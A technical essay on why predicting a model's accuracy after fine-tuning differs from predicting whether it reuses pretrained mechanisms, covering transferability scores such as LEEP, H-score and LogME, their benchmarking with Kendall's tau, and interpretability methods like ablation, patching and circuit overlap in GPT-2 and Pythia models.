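# Why predicting fine-tuned accuracy differs from predicting reuse of pretrained mechanisms

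## Two questions to ask before fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already been trained on a large, general dataset and trains it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. The first, longer stage is called pretraining, and for a language model it consists of predicting the next word in a large body of text. People who fine-tune models usually judge the result by how many new examples the model gets right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their answers, also ask whether the fine-tuned model does the task with mechanisms it had already learned in pretraining.

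Suppose we fine-tune two copies of one base model (the pretrained model before any fine-tuning) on the same small task, which is to finish sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Afterwards each copy picks the right name in 99 of 100 new sentences, so their rows in a table of results would be identical. In the first copy, training strengthened a few attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that already copied the right name before fine-tuning. In the second copy, those heads became inactive, and heads that used to contribute nothing to the task now copy the name.

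The pair is invented, but Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, observed something close to both changes in a single model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on this same task. Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) copied the right name before training and copied it more strongly afterwards. Head L10H10 had been a backup that mattered mainly when other heads failed. After three passes through the data, it worked much like L9H9, and its direct contribution to the right answer had grown from 0.4 to 1.8 logits, the raw scores a model uses to pick its next word.

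Someone about to fine-tune a model can ask two different questions. The first is how accurate the model will be, and the second is whether it will do the task using a mechanism it had before fine-tuning.

The first question is how accurate the fine-tuned model will be, measured as the share of held-out examples (those not used in training) that it gets right. The second is whether the model will reuse a pretrained mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces the behaviour. A mechanism that fine-tuning has strengthened still counts as reused. How much can be added to a mechanism before it no longer counts is a matter of definition, and L10H10 is already an awkward case. The two questions differ because accuracy depends only on the model's answers, so two models that give the same answers have the same accuracy even if their mechanisms differ.

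### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that pretraining set. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to chosen weight matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. A third option is to train only the last layer, which turns the model's final internal state into an answer.

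Training only the last layer cannot create a new attention head, so everything the model computes below that layer is pretrained, and the open question is which parts of it the new layer uses. Adapters and full fine-tuning leave far more room for new mechanisms, and they can reach similar accuracy with quite different weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues in which adapters performed almost as well as full fine-tuning on six text-classification tasks, but added directions to the weight matrices that were nearly at right angles to the pretrained ones.

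Fine-tuning can add new directions to the weights and still leave a model using its old mechanism. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared two models fine-tuned from the language model Llama-7B on the same arithmetic data, one with adapters and one without. Both scored 0.82 on a test of remembering which object is in which box. When all attention heads were disabled except the 72 that did this task in the base model, the two models still scored 0.73 and 0.72. With random sets of 72 heads, they scored 0.01. Both models therefore reached the same accuracy largely through the base model's mechanism, plus some additional heads.

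A fine-tuning recipe includes the method, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the duration, the order of the data and the random seed. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), image classifiers trained on pictures with an artificial cue stopped responding to that cue after fine-tuning at a large learning rate on pictures without it. The training objective matters too. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, adapted one base model to science questions and found that supervised training, which imitates given answers, kept 59.0% of the heads the base model had used for the task. A version that continued from the supervised model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, kept 72.5%. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that supervised training on mathematics activated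 many heads that stayed active, whereas a reinforcement method ended with a few, and the two sets overlapped little. Neither comparison holds accuracy equal, so neither reproduces the opening case, but they suggest that anyone forecasting mechanism has to specify the recipe as well as the base model.

### Heads, blocks and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This list is called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so any later component can use the result.

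Each layer has two kinds of components, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens. At a given position, it computes a weight for each token so far, then brings in information from the tokens with high weights. An MLP block works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

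Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing word is the person who receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does it without fine-tuning. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads they found follow this procedure fairly closely. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to lower the weight on "John" at the final step. Name mover heads, including L9H9, then copy the name that still has a high weight, "Mary", to the output. Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads in seven classes, including helpers, backups and two heads that make the right answer less likely.

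Those 26 heads and their connections form a circuit, a subset of a model's components that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. To test this claim, Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. When they disabled the attention heads outside the circuit, the difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of it.

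In the same measurements, accuracy had little room to improve. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences before fine-tuning, which left at most 0.7 of a percentage point to gain. The logit difference had no such limit, and in the experiment of Chhabra and colleagues it reached 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. When they ran the original circuit on its own inside the tuned model, its logit difference was about 2.2 lower than the enlarged circuit's after three passes, and only 0.41 lower after a hundred. Most of the gain therefore came through heads that were already performing the task before fine-tuning.

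### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means switching it off, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what the model then does worse. Setting the output to zero is a crude method. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, because later components may rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave the drink to whom but keeps the grammar.

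Ablation can distinguish between two networks that have learned the same task. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) reports ablating attention heads one at a time in pretrained networks fine-tuned on a task and in networks trained on it from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply in the fine-tuned networks when certain heads in later layers were removed, while in the networks trained from scratch, only removing first-layer heads did drastic damage.

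A small drop is harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads of GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Someone who ran only that test might have concluded that the name movers did not matter, even though the intact model relied mainly on them to produce the answer.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different input. For example, researchers can run the model on the Mary-and-John sentence but give one head its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" collapses, that head was carrying information the answer depends on. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the replacement to chosen connections to show which later component received the information.

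Patching also works between models. Prakash and colleagues ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same input and moved outputs from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Chhabra and colleagues did this with the attention weights of the IOI heads, and the original model's heads then performed their original functions better. This is good evidence of strengthening, because the patch helps only if the rest of the original mechanism can still use it.

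### Who needs which answer

Someone with five candidate base models and the budget to fine-tune one needs to predict how accurate each would be after fine-tuning. A transferability score is meant to predict this from the base model and the target data, using little compute. If the chosen model then does well on held-out examples, this person doesn't need to know whether it relies on the old heads or new ones.

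Whether a fine-tuned model reuses pretrained mechanisms matters more to someone who has already studied the base model's internals. For example, a researcher who has explained the IOI circuit can predict that a sentence in which both names occur twice should disrupt it, because the circuit picks out the name that occurs twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding remarks such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. (They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.) The first copy in the opening case probably inherits this weakness. The explanation is much less useful for predicting how the second copy behaves, and accuracy on ordinary sentences doesn't show whether either copy has the weakness.

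Someone who has edited particular components to remove or correct a behaviour has a similar worry, because further training may route the behaviour through components the edit never touched. Anyone who monitors a model by recording the activity of particular heads shares this worry, though some of the evidence is encouraging for them. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that ended in random wrong names, the damage appeared inside the known circuit, where the name mover heads lost their ability to copy the right name, so someone monitoring those heads would have seen it. A few passes over correct data restored the original mechanism.

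*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a comparable result in a larger and more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B, using questions on which a cue in the prompt changes the model's answer. After only 50 steps of adapter training on general examples, patching eight heads reversed between 54% and 73% of these changes, compared with at most 3% for random sets of eight. The eight heads had been identified in a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, so knowledge of where to look carried over, though incompletely, since the patch did not reverse the remaining changes.

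It can also be too easy to find that the old circuit is "still in use". Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then ablated them. With one standard extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. If much of a circuit consists of parts that every task needs, its survival after fine-tuning is unsurprising, and an edit aimed at one task may well affect the others.

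Most predictors aim at accuracy, but a few researchers have begun to forecast mechanisms directly. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), for example, uses a very light trial run to estimate which components of Mistral-7B will matter for IOI after full fine-tuning. The two copies in the opening case share a base model and a task, so a score computed from those two things alone is the same for both. It could predict their accuracy perfectly without indicating which copy kept its pretrained heads. Such a score might still track reuse across many models if the models that become accurate also keep their pretrained mechanisms, but someone would have to look inside the models to establish that. The claim to be examined is therefore that evidence that a predictor works for accuracy is not evidence that it works for reuse.

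## How predictors of fine-tuned accuracy work and what they are tested against

Fine-tuning all five candidate models would show which becomes most accurate, but would take five times the budget. A transferability score replaces each of those runs with a short calculation. To compute it, researchers pass the target examples through the base model without changing any weights, record some of the numbers it produces, and measure how closely those numbers relate to the correct labels. Most of these scores were developed for image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three well-known scores are LEEP, the H-score and LogME.

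### Three transferability scores

LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, uses only the probabilities that a base model gives to the labels it learned in pretraining. Suppose a base model can tell cats from cars, and the target task is to tell tigers from buses. The model has no label for either, but it still divides its probability between "cat" and "car" for every photograph. Here are four invented ones:

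| Photo | Correct label | Model's P(cat) | Model's P(car) | LEEP's probability for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tiger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | tiger | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The last column comes from a simple classifier that translates old labels into new ones. The "cat" column adds up to 2.0, and 1.6 of that comes from tigers, so the classifier translates "cat" as "tiger" with probability 0.8 and as "bus" with probability 0.2. By the same calculation, it translates "car" as "bus" with probability 0.8 and as "tiger" with probability 0.2. Photo 1 is 0.9 "cat" and 0.1 "car", so its probability of being a tiger is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

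LEEP is the average logarithm of the last column, which here is -0.39. In general, for n examples x with correct labels y and old labels z, Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, define it as

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ P(yᵢ | zⱼ) · p(zⱼ | xᵢ) ]

where p(zⱼ | xᵢ) is the base model's probability for old label j, and P(yᵢ | zⱼ) is the translation estimated from the target data. The highest possible value is 0. A base model that split every photograph evenly between "cat" and "car" would get log 0.5, or -0.69. The old labels don't have to make sense for the new task. If the model had confidently taken the tigers for cars and the buses for cats, LEEP would still be -0.39, because the translation would simply run the other way.

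Nguyen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for training only a new last layer on the base model's fixed features. The best average log-probability this can reach on the target data is at least as high as LEEP, provided the allowed last layers include LEEP's own simple classifier. The guarantee does not cover full fine-tuning, which also changes the features.

The H-score uses those features directly, meaning the numbers that a model's last hidden layer passes to its output layer. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, which they first presented at a conference in 2019, define it as

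H = tr( cov(f)⁻¹ · cov(E[f | y]) )

f is the list of features, E[f | y] is its average within a class, cov is a covariance matrix (how much the features vary, separately and together), and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the H-score is the variance between class averages divided by the total variance. Suppose the feature is 3 and 1 for the two tigers, and -1 and -3 for the two buses. The class averages are 2 and -2, which have a variance of 4, and the total variance is 5, so the H-score is 0.8. It would be 1 if both tigers had one value and both buses had a different one, and 0 if the two classes had the same average.

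Bao and colleagues say their score, the H-score, has an exact meaning only when the newly trained layers are linear, and they rely on experiments to extend it to ordinary fine-tuning. *PACTran* (2022), which proposes a rival family of scores, objects that the H-score is optimal for a least-squares loss, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

The covariance matrix causes more trouble in practice. A model with 512 features has over 130,000 variances and covariances, too many to estimate accurately from a small dataset. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, found that poor estimates of this matrix make the H-score unstable. When they applied a standard statistical correction, the H-score beat newer scores in many of their comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues trained new last layers on tasks with only 250 images, and the correlation between H-score and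 accuracy was 0.03 for a base model with 512 features and 0.88 for one with 64. Poor covariance estimates probably explain this difference.

LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence) also uses last-layer features and target labels. One could fit a linear model that predicts the labels from the features and see how well it fits, but with many features it may fit well by chance. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, therefore average over all possible weights w of the linear model, instead of choosing the best ones:

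p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) p(w) dw

F is the table of features, with one row per example and D columns. The weights follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/α, and the labels scatter around the linear prediction with variance 1/β. The integral then has an exact solution, whose logarithm is

L(α, β) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α - (n/2) log 2π - (β/2)‖Fm - y‖² - (α/2)‖m‖² - (1/2) log |A|

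with A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy. The vector m holds the most probable weights. The term with ‖Fm - y‖² lowers the score when the linear model fits badly, and the term with ‖m‖² lowers it when a good fit needs large weights. The term with log |A| lowers it further when the fit depends on setting many weights precisely. LogME is the highest value of L over α and β, divided by the number of examples. If there are several classes, You and colleagues treat each one as a separate yes-or-no column and average the results.

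LogME doesn't need the labels used to pretrain the base model, so it also works for models pretrained without labels, including language models. It is also much faster than fine-tuning. In tests by You and colleagues, fine-tuning one image classifier on a dataset of aircraft, including a search for good settings, took 161,000 seconds. LogME took 50 seconds, including 37 to extract the features.

Researchers test the three scores on whether they rank models in the right order, because none of the scores predicts accuracy in percentage points. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) points out that a LogME value of 1 on a task can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with other models' values on the same task.

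### The validation protocol

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, describe the procedure that has become standard for image classifiers. (SITE stands for source-independent transferability estimation, which means scoring a model without access to its pretraining data.) It goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a pool of base models and a target dataset.
2. Fine-tune every model on that dataset many times, with different learning rates and weight decays (a weight decay is a penalty on large weights).
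3. For each model, keep the settings that do best on a validation set, and measure the resulting accuracy on a separate test set. This accuracy is the ground truth.
4. Compute the transferability score of every base model.
5. Measure how far the ranking by score agrees with the ranking by test accuracy.

To test a score meant to predict fine-tuned accuracy without fine-tuning, You et al. fine-tuned ten models on nine datasets, trying every combination of seven learning rates and seven weight decays. This took 49 runs for each model on each dataset, or 4,410 runs in total.

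This procedure never requires examining the internals of a fine-tuned model. The score is computed from the base model, and only the tuned model's test accuracy is measured afterwards. You et al. acknowledge that LogME measures representations before fine-tuning, and they leave the representations after fine-tuning to future work.

The search in steps 2 and 3 may select a large learning rate for one base model and a small one for another, but the ranking includes only the resulting accuracies, not the recipes. This is reasonable for someone who wants the most accurate model and will do the same search. It is less helpful for someone interested in mechanisms, which can depend on the learning rate.

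### Kendall's tau, worked for four models

Step 5 usually relies on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the one with the higher score also has the higher accuracy. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then

τ = (C - D) / (C + D)

so τ is 1 when the two rankings are the same and -1 when one reverses the other.

Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME with four language models on MRPC, a task in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The "D" in some of the models' names marks a smaller version distilled from another model.

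| Model | Fine-tuned accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by LogME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.2% | 1 | 1 |
| BERT-D, uncased | 87.5% | 2 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-D | 86.6% | 3 | 2 |
| BERT-D, cased | 85.6% | 4 | 3 |

Four models make six pairs. LogME wrongly ranks uncased BERT-D below both RoBERTa-D and cased BERT-D, but it orders the other four pairs correctly, so τ = (4 - 2)/6 = 0.33.

Someone choosing a model cares more about the top of the list than the bottom, so most papers report a weighted version of tau. A pair of models with ranks r and s gets a weight of 1/r + 1/s. For example, the pair RoBERTa and uncased BERT-D gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The six weights add up to 6.25. The two wrongly ordered pairs have weights of 0.83 and 0.75, which leaves 4.67 for the correctly ordered ones, so the weighted tau is (4.67 - 1.58)/6.25 = 0.49. The software that You and colleagues used repeats the calculation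 with the ranks by LogME, which gives 0.57. It then averages the two values to get 0.53, which is the value they published.

The weighting helps LogME here because LogME ranked the best model first, but it also makes the score harder to interpret. For unweighted τ, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. The LogME paper applies the same conversion to weighted τ, so it treats 0.5 as a 75% chance of choosing the better of two models. In the example above, the conversion would give 77%, but only four of the six pairs (67%) are in the right order.

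### A fixed ranking does better than the scores

In their own tests on ten image classifiers and nine datasets, You and colleagues found that LogME's weighted tau was about 0.7 or 0.8 on most datasets and about 0.5 on the worst. LEEP did less well, and its correlation was negative on DTD, a dataset of textures. Textures have little to do with the ImageNet categories that LEEP depends on.

These results look good until one considers how easy it is to rank the models in this kind of test. Singh and colleagues examined a standard pool of 11 classifiers, most of them larger and smaller versions of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet. The largest ResNet came first on eight of ten datasets. They then wrote down one fixed ranking, which mostly put larger models first and alternated between the two designs, and used it for every dataset. It doesn't depend on the target task at all. These are the weighted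 taus they found for it and for the two feature-based scores described above:

| Dataset | H-score | LogME | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Food | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

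LogME had the best average of the six scores they tested, and the worst, called GBC, averaged 0.007.

Singh and colleagues designed the fixed ranking to exploit a hierarchy visible in the benchmark, so we can infer little from its 0.91 about how well "choose the biggest ResNet" would work for a different set of models. The result does show that a score can do very well on this benchmark without containing any information about the target task. A weighted tau of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a score has measured how well a particular model suits a particular task.

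Singh and colleagues also removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, which left seven models, one per family. Every score then fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. The size of a difference in score also didn't reliably indicate the size of the accuracy gap. On the pets dataset, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 2.5 or 0.5 percentage points. They recommend comparing models of similar size from different families, on tasks where the best model varies.

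### Earlier studies of stability

Researchers had already noticed that the best score differed from paper to paper. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues investigated this in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), using 715,000 experimental setups. They fine-tuned 17 models on each of 16 datasets for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) and 19 models on each of nine datasets for image classification, a total of 443 combinations of model and dataset. They then created the 715,000 setups by recombining these results, varying the subset of models, the target dataset and which of four measures of agreement they used.

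Which score was best depended heavily on these choices. In segmentation, LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of setups, while NLEEP, a version of LEEP that uses features instead of pretraining labels, was best in only 4%. In image classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. Even within segmentation, changing only the target dataset reordered the scores so much that the average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.23.

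The 715,000 setups reuse the same few hundred results, so they are far from independent tests of LogME. They are still useful for showing how much a conclusion can change when someone picks a slightly different pool of models.

Agostinelli and colleagues also examined a different use of the scores, which is to keep the base model fixed and rank target tasks by how accurate the model will become on them. The LEEP paper's most impressive result came from this setting. Nguyen and colleagues made 200 tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random from CIFAR-100, and LEEP's linear correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.94 for one base model and 0.97 for another.

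However, a task with 100 classes is usually harder than one with two, and LEEP tends to fall as the number of classes rises. Agostinelli and colleagues tested a baseline that used only the number of classes. On tasks built in a similar way from four datasets, it reached an average weighted tau of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for LEEP. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's tau fell to 0.42, so most of its apparent success in this setting came from differences in the number of classes. Ibrahim and colleagues had reported the same kind of problem a year earlier for LEEP and two related scores. They proposed comparing scores with relative rather than raw accuracy when the number of classes varies.

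LEEP did worse at choosing a base model for a given task. Nguyen and colleagues compared nine base models on CIFAR-100, and LEEP predicted their accuracy well when only a new last layer was trained. They report that neither LEEP nor any alternative they tried predicted accuracy well after full fine-tuning. They suggest that the network's size and design, which the scores do not take into account, matter more in that case. They also mention that fine-tuning a whole network until it converges could, in principle, make the result independent of the pretraining task.

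### The same score for every recipe

A transferability score stays the same whatever recipe someone then uses. The accuracies do not. Khoba, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Perturbation*, fine-tuned a pool of ImageNet classifiers on 11 datasets in three ways, and averaged the accuracies over five random seeds. They changed all the weights, or only the last block and the output layer, or only the output layer. These are the average weighted taus for three of the five scores they tested:

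| Score | All weights | Last block and output layer | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| NLEEP | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| NCTI | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

NCTI measures how close a model's features already are to an ideal arrangement in which classes form tight, well-separated clusters. The average across all five scores fell from 0.59 with full fine-tuning to 0.47 when only the last block and the output layer were fine-tuned.

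LogME does worst when only the output layer is trained. This is surprising because its formula describes a linear model on top of unchanged features, which is very close to that setting, so one would expect it to do best there. Part of its success with full fine-tuning may come from a tendency to favour the kinds of model that do well in this pool anyway, an advantage that disappears when the features cannot change. This is a guess, but it fits the success of the fixed ranking.

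You et al. argued that refinements to fine-tuning, such as extra regularisation, rarely change which of two models is better. That may be right for methods that still update the whole network, but the results of Khoba et al. suggest that it does not extend to methods that leave most of the network unchanged. A score validated with full fine-tuning therefore needs a fresh test before it is used for a different method, even if the goal is only to predict accuracy.

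### Language models, few-shot performance and perplexity

The evidence that LogME works for language models is limited. The LogME paper took its fine-tuned accuracies from results published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, for a set of language-understanding tasks, rather than from new fine-tuning runs. LogME ranked the models perfectly on three tasks, but each of those tasks had results for only four models. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect on any one task.

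A fixed ranking does as well as LogME here too. One of the three tasks, QNLI, involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If we apply the order of the four models on QNLI to the other three tasks with four models, including the MRPC example above, we get 16 of 18 pairs right. LogME, computed separately for each task, also gets 16 right. RoBERTa is the most accurate of the four every time, so a task-specific score can add little.

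For language models, we can also use two simpler predictors, few-shot performance and perplexity. To measure few-shot performance, we put a few solved examples of the target task in the prompt, add an unsolved one, and count how often the base model answers correctly. This needs no access to features or weights, and it is the only predictor discussed here that measures whether the base model can already do the task.

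Few-shot accuracy can still be a poor guide to fine-tuned accuracy. A base model may have the knowledge a task requires but give its answers in the wrong format, which a short fine-tuning run could correct. Two models that both answer 60% of few-shot questions correctly could therefore have very different accuracy after fine-tuning if one mostly made format errors and the other misinterpreted the questions. Few-shot accuracy also depends on the solved examples in the prompt and the wording of the instructions, so a fair comparison has to average over several prompts.

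High few-shot accuracy shows that the base model has some mechanism for doing the task before any weights change. Comparing few-shot accuracy with fine-tuned accuracy, as in step 5 of the protocol, would not test whether it predicts that fine-tuning will reuse that mechanism.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( -(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

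If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step, so lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout pretraining with almost no extra computation, because pretraining already minimises its logarithm. Perplexities are directly comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

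Perplexity on general text is one number per model, so it ranks models in the same order for every target task, like the fixed ranking of Singh and colleagues. It could correlate well with fine-tuned accuracy where one model is better at nearly everything, but it cannot identify a model that suits one task and not another. Measuring perplexity on text from the target task would remove that limitation, though the result would then depend much more on how well the model predicts the wording of the questions than on whether it predicts the answers.

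## What counts as reusing a pretrained mechanism

If a base model can already do a task, it has some mechanism that fine-tuning could reuse. To find out whether fine-tuning did reuse it, researchers first have to decide what they are looking for, because "reuse" can mean at least four different things:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The same components matter before and after fine-tuning | Find the task's circuit in both models and count the components they share |
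| Those components still do the same job | Compare what each one attends to and what it adds to the residual stream, or swap outputs between the two models |
| The fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on them | Ablate the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model, and compare the damage with that from ablating other components |
| Their weights have hardly changed | Divide the size of the change by the size of the original weights: ‖W_tuned - W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖ |

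Any one of these claims can be true while at least one of the others is false.

### The same heads can do a different job

In the clearest example, Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences that ended in the repeated name, so the model had to answer "John" instead of "Mary". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to -11.06. Head L9H9, which used to copy "Mary", now raised the score of "John" and lowered the score of "Mary". The heads that lowered the score of "Mary" before fine-tuning now lowered the score of "John".

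These heads still matter, but their job has reversed, so an explanation of the base model would predict the wrong name. If we only listed the heads that matter, we would count them as reused. Ablating the S-inhibition heads, which used to steer attention away from the repeated name, had no significant effect.

L10H10, the backup head that became a regular name mover after ordinary IOI training, is harder to classify. It counts as a shared component because it was already in the base circuit. Chhabra and colleagues treat its new role as a change of mechanism, but a backup head can already copy names, so we could also say fine-tuning strengthened an existing ability.

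The disagreement is about whether "job" means the job of one head or of the whole circuit. The circuit still detects the repeated name, reduces attention to it and copies the other name. Its job is the same, although its heads now divide the copying differently.

A head can also perform the same function after fine-tuning even though the model no longer depends on it. Suppose fine-tuning leaves L9H9 unchanged but trains ten other heads to copy the name more strongly. L9H9 still copies "Mary", but ablating it would hardly affect the answer.

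Small weight changes don't guarantee that any of the other claims hold. A newly trained last layer may use features that the old one didn't use, so different components can matter even though every weight below it is unchanged.

Large weight changes don't rule out reuse either. An attention head decides where to attend by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. In GPT-2, if we doubled every weight and bias that produces a head's queries and halved every one that produces its keys, the products would stay the same, and so would the head's behavior, even though the query weights had changed by 100%. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make this change, but the example shows that the size of a weight change has no fixed relation to its effect on the computation.

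### Circuit overlap and repeated extraction

Researchers usually measure shared components with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Suppose a base model's circuit has 26 heads, the fine-tuned model's circuit has 30, and the two share 22. Together they contain 26 + 30 - 22 = 34 different heads, so the Jaccard index is 22/34, or about 0.65.

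This overlap score falls when a circuit grows, even if the circuit keeps all its original parts. In the ordinary IOI training, Chhabra and colleagues found a circuit that covered 1.92% of the model after one pass through the data and 2.68% after a hundred. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.72 (1.92/2.68). It therefore helps to also report the share of the base circuit that is still present.

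Overlap can also be low when nothing in the model has changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, such as continuing "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". The task was the same in all five conditions, but the words were common in some and rare in others. For each model and condition, the researchers ran the extraction three times with newly sampled words.

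Their extraction algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and removes each one whose loss barely affects the output. The circuits it found in the same model were often quite different, especially in the larger models. These are the average overlaps, counted in connections:

| Model | Two circuits from the same condition | Two circuits from different conditions |
|---|---|---|
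| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions from the same condition. The circuits still worked equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the words sampled for another extraction from the same condition, average accuracy in each model was 99% to 102% of accuracy on the words sampled for the circuits' own extractions.

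They also tested whether the circuits for common and rare words did different things. Some connections appeared in only one condition's circuits. Adding these connections to the core shared by all conditions improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In a second test, they took a model's internal state from a sequence of common words and inserted it while the model processed a sequence of rare words, or the reverse. In the four larger models, the output switched to the answer belonging to the inserted state at least 94% of the time. Swaps within the same condition succeeded at nearly the same rate.

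These tests can detect a real difference between circuits. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The overlap between circuits for different rules was only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

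Redundancy most likely explains the variation. A model may have several routes that carry the same information, and small differences in the data affect which of them ACDC keeps. All 75 circuits come from models that had not been fine-tuned, so they provide no direct evidence about what fine-tuning changes. The tests could also miss differences at particular token positions or inside a component.

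The result shows how low the overlap can be when the model hasn't changed. An overlap of 0.4 between the circuits extracted before and after fine-tuning would suggest a large change in Pythia-70m, but in Pythia-1.4b it is about what we would get by extracting the circuit twice from the same model. A study of fine-tuning therefore needs to repeat the extraction on the unchanged base model.

Keeping only the connections that appear in most extractions also makes circuits more stable. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

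### Overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap can be misleading too. Li and Subramani studied six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy school science questions, and difficult ones. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked every attention head and MLP block by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

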